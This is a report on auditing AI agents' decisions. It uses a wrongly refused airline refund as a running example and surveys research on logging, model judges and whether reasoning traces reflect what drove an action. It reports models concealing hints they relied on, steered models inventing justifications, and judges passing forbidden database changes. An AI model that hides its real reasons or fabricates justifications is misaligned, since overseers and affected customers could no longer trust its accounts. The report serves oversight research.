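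A deployer can also lose the summaries without noticing. They are on by default for Claude Opus 4.6 but off by default for Opus 4.7 and newer models. A company that upgraded from one to the other without changing this setting would have no summaries in its logs from that day on. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent and finding a 600-character signature with no reasoning text. The title goes too far, since Anthropic states that the text it displays is a summary. But a firm that first looks at its logs after a serious complaint could also find the reasoning text missing.

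According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return summaries. Google's documentation for its Gemini models described a similar system in 2025, with optional summaries and encrypted "thought signatures".

The providers say they restrict access to their models' reasoning for safety and to protect the models. OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers the older models o3 and o4-mini, that it shows reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". Its current guide gives distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, as the reason for restricting the reuse of encrypted reasoning. Anthropic says that its summaries help to prevent misuse. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that it encrypts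 the reasoning to hinder distillation, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

These are serious reasons, though they also coincide with the providers' commercial interest in not being copied.

Encrypted reasoning is of little use as evidence. OpenAI discards it if the deployer switches to another family of models and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, if the deployer edits anything that came before it, such as a tool output. Anthropic applies a similar rule on its newest models, and on several of them only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it. An outside auditor with the airline's complete log therefore could not resume the run from her own account with the original reasoning in place. The airline itself could not change a fact early in a long run to see what happened while holding the agent's later reasoning fixed.

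Open-weight models avoid these restrictions because their developers publish the numerical weights, so other companies can run the models on their own computers. OpenAI has released such models under the name gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host them through one common type of interface to return the raw trace unless the user opts out. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

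An airline that ran an open-weight model could save every word of the agent's reasoning. This would still be only the agent's stated reason for a decision, but the airline could compare all of it with the log. If the open model made more mistakes than the hosted one, the airline would also have more wrong refusals to explain.

With a hosted model, the airline should request summaries and label them as such in its log. It can also require the agent to fill in a short form before refusing a refund, naming the rule and the facts it relied on. The form is no more trustworthy than a reasoning trace, but the airline can always read it and would see if the insurance field was empty.

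### Personal data and retention

A complete log of the refund records the passenger's name, travel plans and illness. The GDPR bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, while the logging duties described earlier set minimum periods for some systems. The airline has to keep the log long enough for passengers to complain and for the airline to answer, and then delete it.

Deleting only the most sensitive details can be worse than deleting everything. If the airline deleted the mention of the passenger's illness and kept the rest, the log would show a 30-hour-old booking and a refusal, which would look like a correct decision. It would be safer to mark each deletion, or to move the sensitive passages to a separate store with the same deletion date that fewer people can open.

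Anthropic warns that encrypted reasoning can contain private information that nobody sees when inspecting a transcript. The airline might therefore hold a passage about the passenger's illness that it can't redact or include in its reply when she requests her data. The simplest solution is to delete the encrypted text together with the conversation it belongs to.

Some companies go further and arrange for the provider to keep no data. This protects customers, but the encrypted copy in the deployer's log may then be the only one. Once the deployer deletes it, the provider may have no trace to give a regulator that demands it.

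### Logs split between suppliers

If an airline buys its model, booking database and payment service from three suppliers, the records of one run will be spread over four companies. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that ordinary logs are inadequate here because they cover the failures of single components, whereas the harm may come from how the components work together. They call for explicit provenance, a record that lets someone measure each party's contribution to a harm, trace it to evidence and intervene before the harm is irreversible.

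They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

*κ*(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ]

Here *p* is the party, *ω* is the harm, *τ* is the run, and *τ*₋ₚ is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Suppose the booking database had returned an old record without the insurance. Because a model's output varies, the airline reruns the case many times with each record. The agent refuses in 95% of runs with the old record and 15% with the correct one, so the database supplier's contribution to the refusal is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. The airline can calculate this only if its own log contains the record the agent received and the supplier can show what the correct record was.

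Hu and colleagues judge responsibility both by causation and by what each party knew, or should have known, before the harm. If the supplier had warned that its records could be an hour out of date, the airline could have foreseen wrong refusals. The airline should therefore keep its suppliers' warnings and documentation with its logs.

The researchers acknowledge that *κ* is a theoretical quantity that evidence can only approximate. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the early part of a run can help predict whether it will fail. They trained monitoring software to make this prediction, and on four benchmarks it did much better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, for example, a poorly chosen search about a quarter of the way through was associated with a 51% risk of failure. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not limiting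 what it retrieves. But predicting a failure does not show who caused it, and the experiment did not test that attribution.

The most practical and cheapest part of their proposal is a list that links every component to the company that built, deployed or maintains it. The airline can use this list to find out whom to ask, even without a measure of causation. The airline can also add a contractual right to obtain each supplier's records within a few days, and require suppliers to store the run identifier and synchronise their clocks.

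Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that such record-keeping is expensive, slows down useful systems and favours large firms. They reply that adoption depends more on public trust than on capability, and cite research on self-driving cars. This is a reason to keep good records in general, but a firm cannot use it to decide how many records it needs. An airline could reasonably keep fewer records for an agent that answers questions about baggage sizes than for one that refuses refunds.

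### Retired models

Providers eventually withdraw their older models. The airline can then still read what its agent did, but it can no longer rerun the case on the same model. If it tests a newer model and that model pays the refund, the airline learns that the mistake has probably stopped, but it still does not know why the old model made it.

The airline should therefore record the exact model version, because the product name may later refer to a different version. It should test disputed decisions while the model is still available and add the results to the explanation packet. Before it switches models, it can also rerun a sample of past refusals on the old one, including cases nobody has complained about yet.

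With an open-weight model, the airline can keep a copy of the weights, along with the software and settings it used, and repeat the run years later. For a critical operation, this may be a better reason to choose open weights than the readable reasoning trace. A company that prefers a hosted model can try to negotiate access for investigations after the withdrawal date before it signs the contract.

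## Reconstructing what the agent did from its log

The log of the refused refund has seven lines, and an employee who knows both refund rules can read it in a minute. Longer tasks leave much longer logs. In Vineis and colleagues' experiments, one run's log plus the instructions for explaining it could exceed 250,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. Companies therefore want software to turn a log into an account of events, and that software usually relies on another language model. It can look for broken rules, or compare each of the agent's actions with the evidence the agent had at the time.

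### Looking for broken rules in 50 airline runs

Chaduvula and colleagues took the first approach in the 50 airline runs described earlier. The tasks came from TAU-bench, a benchmark in which an agent answers simulated customers and uses tools to search for, change and cancel bookings. The agent used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and GPT-5 judged its runs. The six criteria covered fitting actions to the goal, keeping to a plan, choosing suitable tools, calling them correctly, keeping track of the facts and recovering from errors. The judge was not given the outcomes of the runs, so it could not base its judgements on them.

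State-tracking consistency, or keeping track of the facts, separated failures from successes best. The judge flagged violations in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. An agent violates it if, for example, it keeps using an old travel date after the customer has changed it. The researchers describe failures that develop slowly: the early steps look reasonable, small inconsistencies accumulate, and the agent finally makes a tool call from which it cannot recover.

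Incorrect tool calls showed the opposite pattern. The judge flagged them in 31.6% of failed runs but 45.2% of successful ones, perhaps because agents often noticed such mistakes and corrected them. Someone explaining a bad outcome therefore cannot stop at the first broken rule in the log, because that violation may not have contributed to it.

### What the percentages rest on

According to the study's abstract, inconsistent tracking reduces the probability of success by 49%. Runs without the flag succeeded 73.5% of the time and runs with it 37.5% of the time. That is a fall of 36 percentage points, and the 49% is relative:

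(73.5 − 37.5) / 73.5 ≈ 0.49

"Reduces" is also too strong, because nobody changed how well the agent tracked facts to see whether it then succeeded more often. A difficult task could cause both the inconsistency and the failure. The researchers say their method supports mainly correlational conclusions.

For 50 runs, these percentages fit only one set of whole numbers:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
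|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for inconsistent tracking | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Total | 19 | 31 | 50 |

But elsewhere in the paper, Chaduvula and colleagues report 28 successes and 22 failures. The two sets of totals cannot both be right for the same runs. The discrepancy probably does not reverse the finding. If three of the unflagged successes were really failures, the judge would have flagged 45% of failures and 21% of successes. If the three misclassified runs were flagged successes instead, the gap would be wider.

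The sample is a bigger concern. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 3% of samples of this size even if the flag had nothing to do with failure. The researchers tried six flags, so the chance that at least one of them would show such a gap is closer to 15%. The result is a good reason to check first whether an agent lost track of a fact, but it does not establish a general rule about how agents fail.

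The second benchmark, AssistantBench, supports even weaker conclusions, because the agent succeeded in only two of 33 web research tasks. (That is 6%, although the paper gives an accuracy of 17.39%, possibly because the benchmark awards partial credit.) The judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither success, and the paper calls this problem a hard blocker. But even if the flags were unrelated to success, there would be about a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

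### Why feature scores did not locate the fault

Chaduvula and colleagues also tried SHAP, a feature-scoring method described earlier, on the airline runs. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no values, one for each criterion, and fitted a simple statistical model that predicted success from these values. SHAP then scored how much each value contributed to the predictions. Fitting actions to the goal had the highest average score, 0.47, followed by fact tracking and correct tool calls at about 0.42 each. The other three scored below 0.13.

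This is a reasonable summary of the 50 runs, but it cannot explain any single run. Suppose an agent overlooks a passenger's insurance in one run and confuses two passengers' bookings in another, and the judge flags only inconsistent tracking in both. The two runs then have the same six values, so SHAP must give them the same scores. Compressing the runs into these values removed the steps and tool outputs. The scores also explain why the statistical model predicted failure, not why the agent acted as it did.

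No method could have recovered the step from six values, so the experiment is a slightly unfair test of SHAP. The judge had the whole log, and a reader can trace its flag back to the relevant passage. But the researchers did not compare the judge's flags with human readings of the same runs. Their claim that this approach consistently locates the breakdown is plausible but still needs that test.

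### Comparing actions with evidence

Vineis and colleagues use software that first converts the log to a standard format. A model then splits the user's goal into requirements the agent had to establish, each small enough to check separately. For every step, the model proposes which requirements the agent was treating as settled and what evidence there was for each, and it must cite a log entry for every proposal. Ordinary code rejects citations to entries that do not exist or are of the wrong type. It also compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and labels any mismatch. Finally, a model writes a narrative, using only the resulting report.

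The comparison relies on three yes-or-no values for each requirement *r* at each step *t*:

- *β*ₜ(*r*) is 1 if the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled.
- *ε*ₜ^int(*r*) is 1 if the agent's own text, such as its reasoning or a tool input, supports it.
- *ε*ₜ^ext(*r*) is 1 if something from outside the agent, such as a tool output, supports it.

Three such values can combine in eight ways, and each combination has a label. The examples below all concern the requirement to establish that the passenger has insurance.

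| *β* | *ε*^int | *ε*^ext | Label | What it would look like at the airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded | The booking record shows insurance, the reasoning notes it, and the agent pays under the illness rule |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self-grounded | Only the agent's reasoning mentions insurance, and the agent pays |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded | The record shows insurance, and the agent pays without having mentioned it |
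| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap | Nothing shows insurance, and the agent asks her whether she has any |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | Nothing shows insurance, and the agent pays as if she had it |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed internal evidence | Only the agent's reasoning mentions insurance, and the agent refuses without considering it |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence | The record shows insurance, the reasoning never mentions it, and the agent refuses without considering it |
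| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed recognition | The record shows insurance, the reasoning repeats it, and the agent still refuses without considering it |

The researchers treat the first four labels as agreement between behaviour and evidence. A company should be more suspicious of the label "self-grounded", because an agent's behaviour can agree with its own text when the text is wrong. If an agent writes that a passenger has insurance and pays her on that basis, the insurance may still not exist. An auditor would want a record from outside the agent before accepting the payment.

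### The refund through the labels

In her message, the passenger says only that she is ill and wants a refund for booking K7Q. A model that split this request into requirements might list finding the booking and paying the refund but omit insurance. The method would then miss the same fact the agent missed. The airline should therefore add requirements from its refund policy, under which the agent must establish how long ago she booked, whether she has insurance and whether she is ill. It should use the policy itself rather than the agent's instructions, which might be out of date.

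The labels depend on what the log contains just before the refusal. The refusal relies on the time of booking, which is in the booking record. If the airline has only the provider's summary, "Checking the refund window", this requirement is externally grounded, because the summary doesn't include the result of the check. It is fully grounded if the airline has the full reasoning trace, which records that the window has passed.

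The insurance appears in the tool output but not in the reasoning or the refusal. It is labelled "missed external evidence", and this is the most useful line in the report because it points to the omission.

The illness is harder to label. The passenger reported it, so the evidence came from outside the agent, and the refusal does not take it into account. But her message shows only that she says she is ill. If the policy requires a doctor's note, the log contains no evidence that she met that requirement, and the label would be a genuine gap. Unless the airline words its requirements carefully, the label will depend on an ambiguity in its own policy.

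A reasoning trace also adds something to the log here. If the trace had included "she has insurance" before the agent refused, the label would change from missed external evidence to missed recognition. The airline would know that the model had at least written the fact down, and could look more closely at how the agent applied the illness rule. With only a summary, the airline cannot tell which label is right.

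Neither label shows that the refusal was wrong. Vineis and colleagues did not design the method to judge outcomes, and an agent can overlook evidence that would have made no difference. The airline still has to compare the facts with its two rules.

### How accurate the reports and narratives were

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 runs. Three agents answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and two of them also answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. The agents mostly searched, calculated and read files. None paid refunds or changed a customer's account, so the results may not fully apply to business operations.

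For 32 of the runs, a person wrote a reference report directly from the log. The researchers then scored each generated report by how much of the reference it reproduced:

fidelity = matched requirements / all requirements in the reference, added up over every step

The full method scored 0.816. When the researchers asked the same model to fill in the same kind of report in one go, it scored 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero.

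The gap is very large, partly because the measure is strict. The researchers devised it themselves and gave no credit for a requirement if any detail was wrong, including the evidence cited for it. A report could describe a run sensibly and still score close to zero. The score of 0.061 suggests that a single request to a model is a poor way to get an account in which every claim cites the right log entry. It does not mean that 94% of the model's statements were false.

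The full method did worst on runs from TRAIL, an existing collection whose logs consist mostly of the agent's reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside tools. It scored 0.644 on these runs, compared with 0.904 and 0.842 for the two agents with fuller logs. The comparison included only eight TRAIL runs, but the lower score makes sense because the method looks for mismatches between behaviour and outside evidence, and these logs contain little of either.

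The narratives matter more to most readers, since few customers or managers will study a table of requirements. People rated 97% of the full method's narratives positively overall. When a model wrote the narratives straight from the raw log, people rated only 31% positively and rejected 46% outright as accounts of what had happened in the run, though they thought 73% covered the essential information. A company that asks a model to "explain this log" can therefore easily get a wrong answer that seems complete.

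Direct prompting also failed to produce a narrative for 99 of the 548 runs, even after 20 attempts, mainly on the longer and more complex logs.

In a third arrangement, the model filled in the report in one go and the careful narrator then wrote it up. People found 90% of these narratives faithful to the report but only 55% satisfactory overall, because the narrator had accurately repeated bad reports. Someone therefore has to check at least the important claims in a narrative against the log, not just against the report.

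A model also rated the narratives, much more leniently than people did. Of the 23 directly prompted narratives that both rated, people approved 22% and the model 83%. (The 31% above covers all 26 such narratives that people rated.) The model gave a negative overall rating to only three of the 18 that people had rated negatively overall.

It did better with a narrower task. When the researchers gave it their structured report and asked whether each narrative was faithful to the report, it caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful to the run.

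### How far to trust a model judge

A company that reviews thousands of runs will probably use a model judge for some of them, but several studies of customer-service agents suggest that the judge would miss serious errors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations on a later version of TAU-bench. A judge that read the conversation and tool calls gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2%. The judge was consistently lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

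Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking that was not eligible. The judge passed all 11. Giving it the policy did not help, and it caught at most one when given the complete text instead of a shortened version. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the people had found nothing wrong.

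Im compared these judges with a simple rule that uses no model and checks only whether the agent should have changed the database and whether it did. The study defined the 11 errors partly by an unexpected change to the database, so it is unsurprising that the rule caught all of them. People judged the agent's decision to change or not change data wrong in 53 conversations, and the rule caught 24 of these. Most of the ones it missed involved changes that were expected but had the wrong content or timing.

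Still, the rule works well for the refused refund. The airline's policy required a payment, and the payment system shows that the agent made none. A judge reading the polite refusal might well pass it, but software could flag the case within seconds if someone has specified when a payment is due.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. When Im and a colleague annotated the cases, they agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy 65% of the time, and 74% after meeting to clarify the criterion. If two careful readers cannot agree on what a policy requires, the company should rewrite the policy before attributing errors to the judge.

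A judge's accuracy depends as much on what it reads as on which model it is. *trajectory-judge* by Mohammadi (2026) describes a simulated refund desk at which he planted faults in correct runs, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. With the full log and instructions to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

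But it rarely checked the final reply. It caught one of four invented promises every time and almost never noticed the other three. The models in this experiment were small and fairly old, and planted faults may be simpler than real ones. The perfect score is therefore unlikely to hold in a live refund department.

Problems that the judge records can also be hard to find if its form has no suitable category for them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied test conversations with their own company's food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality gate reported none. The judge had often detected a problem, however. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, but filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no category for losing track of an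 order. In any case, the gate did not use the judge's scores. An airline with a similar form could have a note about overlooked insurance filed under the wrong category and never find it.

Long conversations make this harder. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the rule that governed each of an agent's turns and say whether the agent had broken it. The best general-purpose model got every turn right in about half of the airline, insurance and healthcare conversations. These averaged almost 17 turns, so a few errors per hundred turns were enough to leave many conversations with at least one mistake. The researchers had also selected violations that were hard to detect. When they examined GPT-5's mistakes, they found it too strict with turns that followed the rules and too lenient with those that broke them. In the airline conversations, for example, it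 accepted behaviour that resembled what a rule required but did not satisfy the rule. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled when they had to follow all its actions through a long log.

Judges do better with precise questions. "Did the agent take the insurance into account before it refused?" is much easier to answer than "Did the agent handle this case well?" In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge received notes listing what the agent had to achieve in each task. Its agreement with people was between 0.84 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted cases that people found ambiguous as agreement, but the result fits the other studies.

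A company can test its own judge as Mohammadi did. The airline could take 50 runs in which its agent correctly paid insured passengers who were ill, and copy each one, changing the outcome to a refusal. The judge's score for detecting the error is the share of altered runs it flags minus the share of originals it flags. If it flags 80% of the altered runs and 70% of the originals, its score is only 10 percentage points.

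The airline also has to give the judge the whole log. Im found a safeguard that repeatedly blocked a legitimate change to an order because its software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. The order's status, which the safeguard needed, began at character 950.

### The finished account

For the refused refund, an account of events could read as follows:

> The passenger wrote at 14:02:10 that she was ill and wanted a refund for booking K7Q. At 14:02:14 the booking database returned a booking made 30 hours earlier, with insurance. At 14:02:18 the agent refused the refund because more than 24 hours had passed. It did not mention her insurance or illness in the refusal, and it did not request a payment or ask an employee for help. The refund policy in force covered insured passengers who were ill.

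A log entry or a saved document supports every sentence in the account, and an employee could write the whole account without a model. For a longer run, a model could draft it and an employee could check the sentences on which the outcome depends. The account can then serve as the evidence in an explanation packet.

The log does not show whether the model registered the insurance and set it aside or never registered it. The wording is therefore not "the agent ignored the insurance" or "the agent did not notice the insurance", since each suggests an answer. Vineis and colleagues infer what an agent treats as settled from its next action, so even their label of missed external evidence describes behaviour. They accept that they can explain only what the log records. Chaduvula and colleagues likewise say that they do not aim to explain the model's internal workings, so the airline cannot learn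 from either method why the model refused.

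## Whether the stated reasoning produced the action

Before it refused the refund, the airline's agent wrote that the 24-hour window had passed. That sentence may have led to the refusal, or the model may have been about to refuse anyway. The log looks the same in both cases, so researchers change what a model has written and observe whether it then acts differently.

### Two routes from the prompt to the action

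A model's prompt is everything it reads before it starts to reason, including tool outputs such as the booking record. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two ways the prompt can affect the model's final action. The prompt can shape the reasoning trace, which then shapes the action. It can also affect the action directly, because the model can still read the prompt when it acts and doesn't have to use what it wrote in the trace.

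Let *p* be the prompt, *c* the trace and *a* the action. An experiment can then measure each route separately:

effect of the trace = Pr[*a* | *p*, *c*′] − Pr[*a* | *p*, *c*]

direct effect = Pr[*a* | *p*′, *c*] − Pr[*a* | *p*, *c*]

Here *c*′ is a different trace and *p*′ a different prompt. Suppose the agent refuses in 90% of runs with the real booking record and its own trace. Researchers replace the trace with one concluding that the illness rule applies, and refusals fall to 10%, so the effect of the trace is −0.80. They then restore the original trace and change the record to show that the passenger booked 20 hours ago. If refusals fall only to 85%, the direct effect of the record is −0.05, and the model is relying on its own statement about the window rather than on the record. Changing the record and letting the agent write a new trace would measure the record's direct effect and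 its effect through the trace together.

A large effect does not make a trace faithful. Jia and her co-authors set three requirements, in which *H* measures uncertainty and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another:

| Requirement | Definition | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | *H*(*A* \| *C*) is low | Someone who reads only the trace can predict the refusal |
| Completeness | *I*(*P*; *A* \| *C*) ≈ 0 | Reading the prompt as well would not improve her prediction |
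| Necessity | *A* depends causally on *C* | Changing the trace changes the action |

A trace that meets all three conditions can still mislead. Suppose a confidential instruction to keep refunds down leads the model to write only about the 24-hour rule, and the model then refuses the refund because of what it wrote. The trace predicts the refusal, the prompt adds nothing to that prediction, and a different trace would have changed the outcome. But the passenger would still not learn why the model considered only one of the two rules.

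### Early experiments with hints

The best-known early test is in Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a feature designed to bias the answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but none of the traces mentioned it. The traces stayed roughly constant while the answers changed, which suggests that the prompt affected the answers directly.

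In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, adding hints to the questions. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* gives the example of a note saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). The models often switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), a separate study by a different Jia, they disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

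These figures do not apply to other models. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than its predecessors, which made the test less informative. When Jia and colleagues looked only at science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%.

### Swapped reasoning in an agent that moves files

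Hint tests mostly use exam questions. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied agents that had to track changing facts, which is closer to handling a booking. Their agent has to archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. Occasionally a background job flips the lock on one file and reports which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history in its prompt.

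Reasoning reduced the share of attempted moves and deletions that targeted locked files. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 22.8% without reasoning to between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier text the agent could still read. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The researchers then built pairs of histories that were identical except for whether one file was locked, and let the model write its reasoning for each. Next they swapped the reasoning between the two histories. For Qwen3-8B, the agent moved the file in this many of 114 pairs:

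| | Reasoning written for the locked file | Reasoning written for the unlocked file |
|---|---|---|
| The file is locked | 0 | 43 |
| The file is unlocked | At most 2 | 45 |

The difference across the top row is the effect of the trace, 43 out of 114, or 38 percentage points. The difference down either column is the direct effect, which is less than two points. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs when it had the wrong reasoning. In both models, the agent acted on what it appeared to have written, even when the history in its context showed that this was false.

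The content of the reasoning mattered too. On a set of saved histories, Qwen3-8B directed 49% of its attempts at locked files without reasoning, 47% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, and 6% with its own reasoning. An accurate table of every lock, placed just before the command, reduced the figure only to 32%, and the model often tried to move a file that the table listed as locked. An agent can therefore have the right fact in its context and still not act on it, as seems to have happened with the passenger's insurance.

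Identifying which part of a trace produced the action is harder. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences stating whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan it had written, not the fact it had based the plan on. Someone investigating a refusal could easily edit the sentence that looks like the reason, see no change and wrongly conclude that the trace had no influence.

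Qwen3.5-9B looks like an exception in another set of pairs, where the lock had flipped once since the start and the agent had to update what it had read. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B hardly reacted to it. It moved the locked file in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped reasoning. Reasoning still had a large effect on this model, which moved the locked file in 98 pairs when it had none. With its own reasoning, it rarely moved the file in either version, so the two traces probably led to much the same cautious action and swapping them made little difference.

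The reasoning written at the disputed step is the best place to start when reading a log. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before each action cut its violations by 20.9 percentage points, while also letting it reread its earlier reasoning cut them by only another 0.5 points. Rereading helped more in episodes twice as long, but it could also do harm. In one test, Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning after a file described as unlocked in an old note had since been locked. It moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when it could not read the note. A company whose agents keep notes between steps should check whether a disputed action followed an outdated note.

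### Choices that settle before the text ends

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a choice forms. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a simple maze in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted the model at many points in each trace and made it choose left, right, up or down.

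Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the average probability of the move the model eventually made was 0.35, only slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four moves. By the last quarter it was 0.92. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the trace. In traces with an identifiable sentence committing to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier.

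The second half of the trace can still matter, because new text can overturn the model's choice even after it has settled. The researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave its preferred move a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. When that probability was 0.95 or higher, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. In a business setting, the new text might come from the agent itself or from a document it retrieves.

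Okcu and colleagues also gave the model the start of a trace from a different position in the maze, where it had made a different move. The model then assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move from that other position, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the current one. The text strongly affected the model's choice of move, as it affected the outcome in the file experiment.

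Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They studied a simpler choice, whether to call a tool, in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, on each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) from before it had written any reasoning. The probe could predict the choice, scoring above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

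A choice can be predictable before the model has made it. If a user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, anyone reading the request could predict the tool call. The early prediction also differed from the one at the end of the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases, so the reasoning may sometimes have changed the outcome.

To test for a causal link, the researchers used steering, which meant altering the activations to make a tool call more or less likely. At full strength, steering changed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. The models often wrote reasoning that supported the new choice. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play a song with only a volume control available, it originally wrote that it couldn't. After steering, it wrote that the volume control must be the right function, and it set the volume to 100. In one set of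 tests, two models used as judges gave the same classification to 58 of the changed decisions. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included invented facts or intentions that supported the tool call.

That is good evidence that a model can write a plausible justification for a choice imposed on it, but weaker evidence that the justification had no effect on the choice. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the altered activations could have changed the trace, and the trace could have changed the action. Steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call worked in 62% of cases with reasoning turned on but only 29% with it turned off. If the trace had no effect on the action, turning reasoning on should not have made steering more effective. But the longer text gave steering more words to act on, which might explain part of the difference.

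### Easy and hard tasks

Differences in how much the model needed to work out in writing explain much of the apparent conflict between these experiments. Jia and Mu tested this by taking questions that a model had answered correctly, planting an error in one step of its reasoning, deleting everything after that step and letting the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the final answer was then wrong.

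| Questions given to Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy before the change | Planted errors that spread |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The last figure is probably too high, because human annotators reclassified many of these cases. In a random sample, they put the rate at 24% for hard reasoning, 15% for general knowledge and zero for school mathematics, which leaves the order unchanged. Comparing subjects within the general-knowledge questions avoids some of the other problems, because these questions all have four options and the researchers planted the same kinds of error in them. The share of errors that spread ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts.

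Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The exception was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained specifically to reason, in which at most 16.8% of errors spread on any of the three sets. This exception matters because companies usually build agents on models trained to reason. But a low rate of spreading errors does not prove that the trace has no effect, since a model that writes "wait, that number is wrong" and corrects itself has plainly used its trace.

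A model's action tends to follow its written reasoning when the model needs that reasoning to reach a conclusion. If the answer is obvious to the model, it is more likely to have made its choice before writing the reasoning. Most of the findings fit this pattern. Moving files safely required the model to replay a series of events, and its actions followed its text. In the maze, the model needed roughly the first half of its reasoning to settle on a preference, then kept writing. Deciding whether any available tool fits a request often takes little working out, and a probe could usually predict that choice in advance.

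The refund decision involves two short rules and three facts, which a capable model can probably combine without writing anything down. The trace could therefore easily have had no effect on the decision. But difficulty depends on the model, and this one got the case wrong, so it may have needed the written reasoning.

A company can get a rough indication of whether an agent's decisions depend on its reasoning by rerunning a sample of cases with reasoning turned off, if its provider allows this. If the decisions become much worse, the agent needs the trace for this kind of work, and the trace is more likely to contain what mattered. If the decisions stay the same, the trace may still have influenced the original ones, but the company has less reason to assume so.

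All the models in these four experiments are open and fairly small, at about 20 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers choose such models because the models' reasoning can be rewritten and their activations inspected. Nobody outside the providers can repeat the experiments on the large hosted models that most companies use. A larger model can probably do more without writing out its reasoning, so the boundary between easy and hard tasks is likely to be different, and these percentages are not a reliable guide to a company's own agent.

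### The dispute over whether a trace is an explanation

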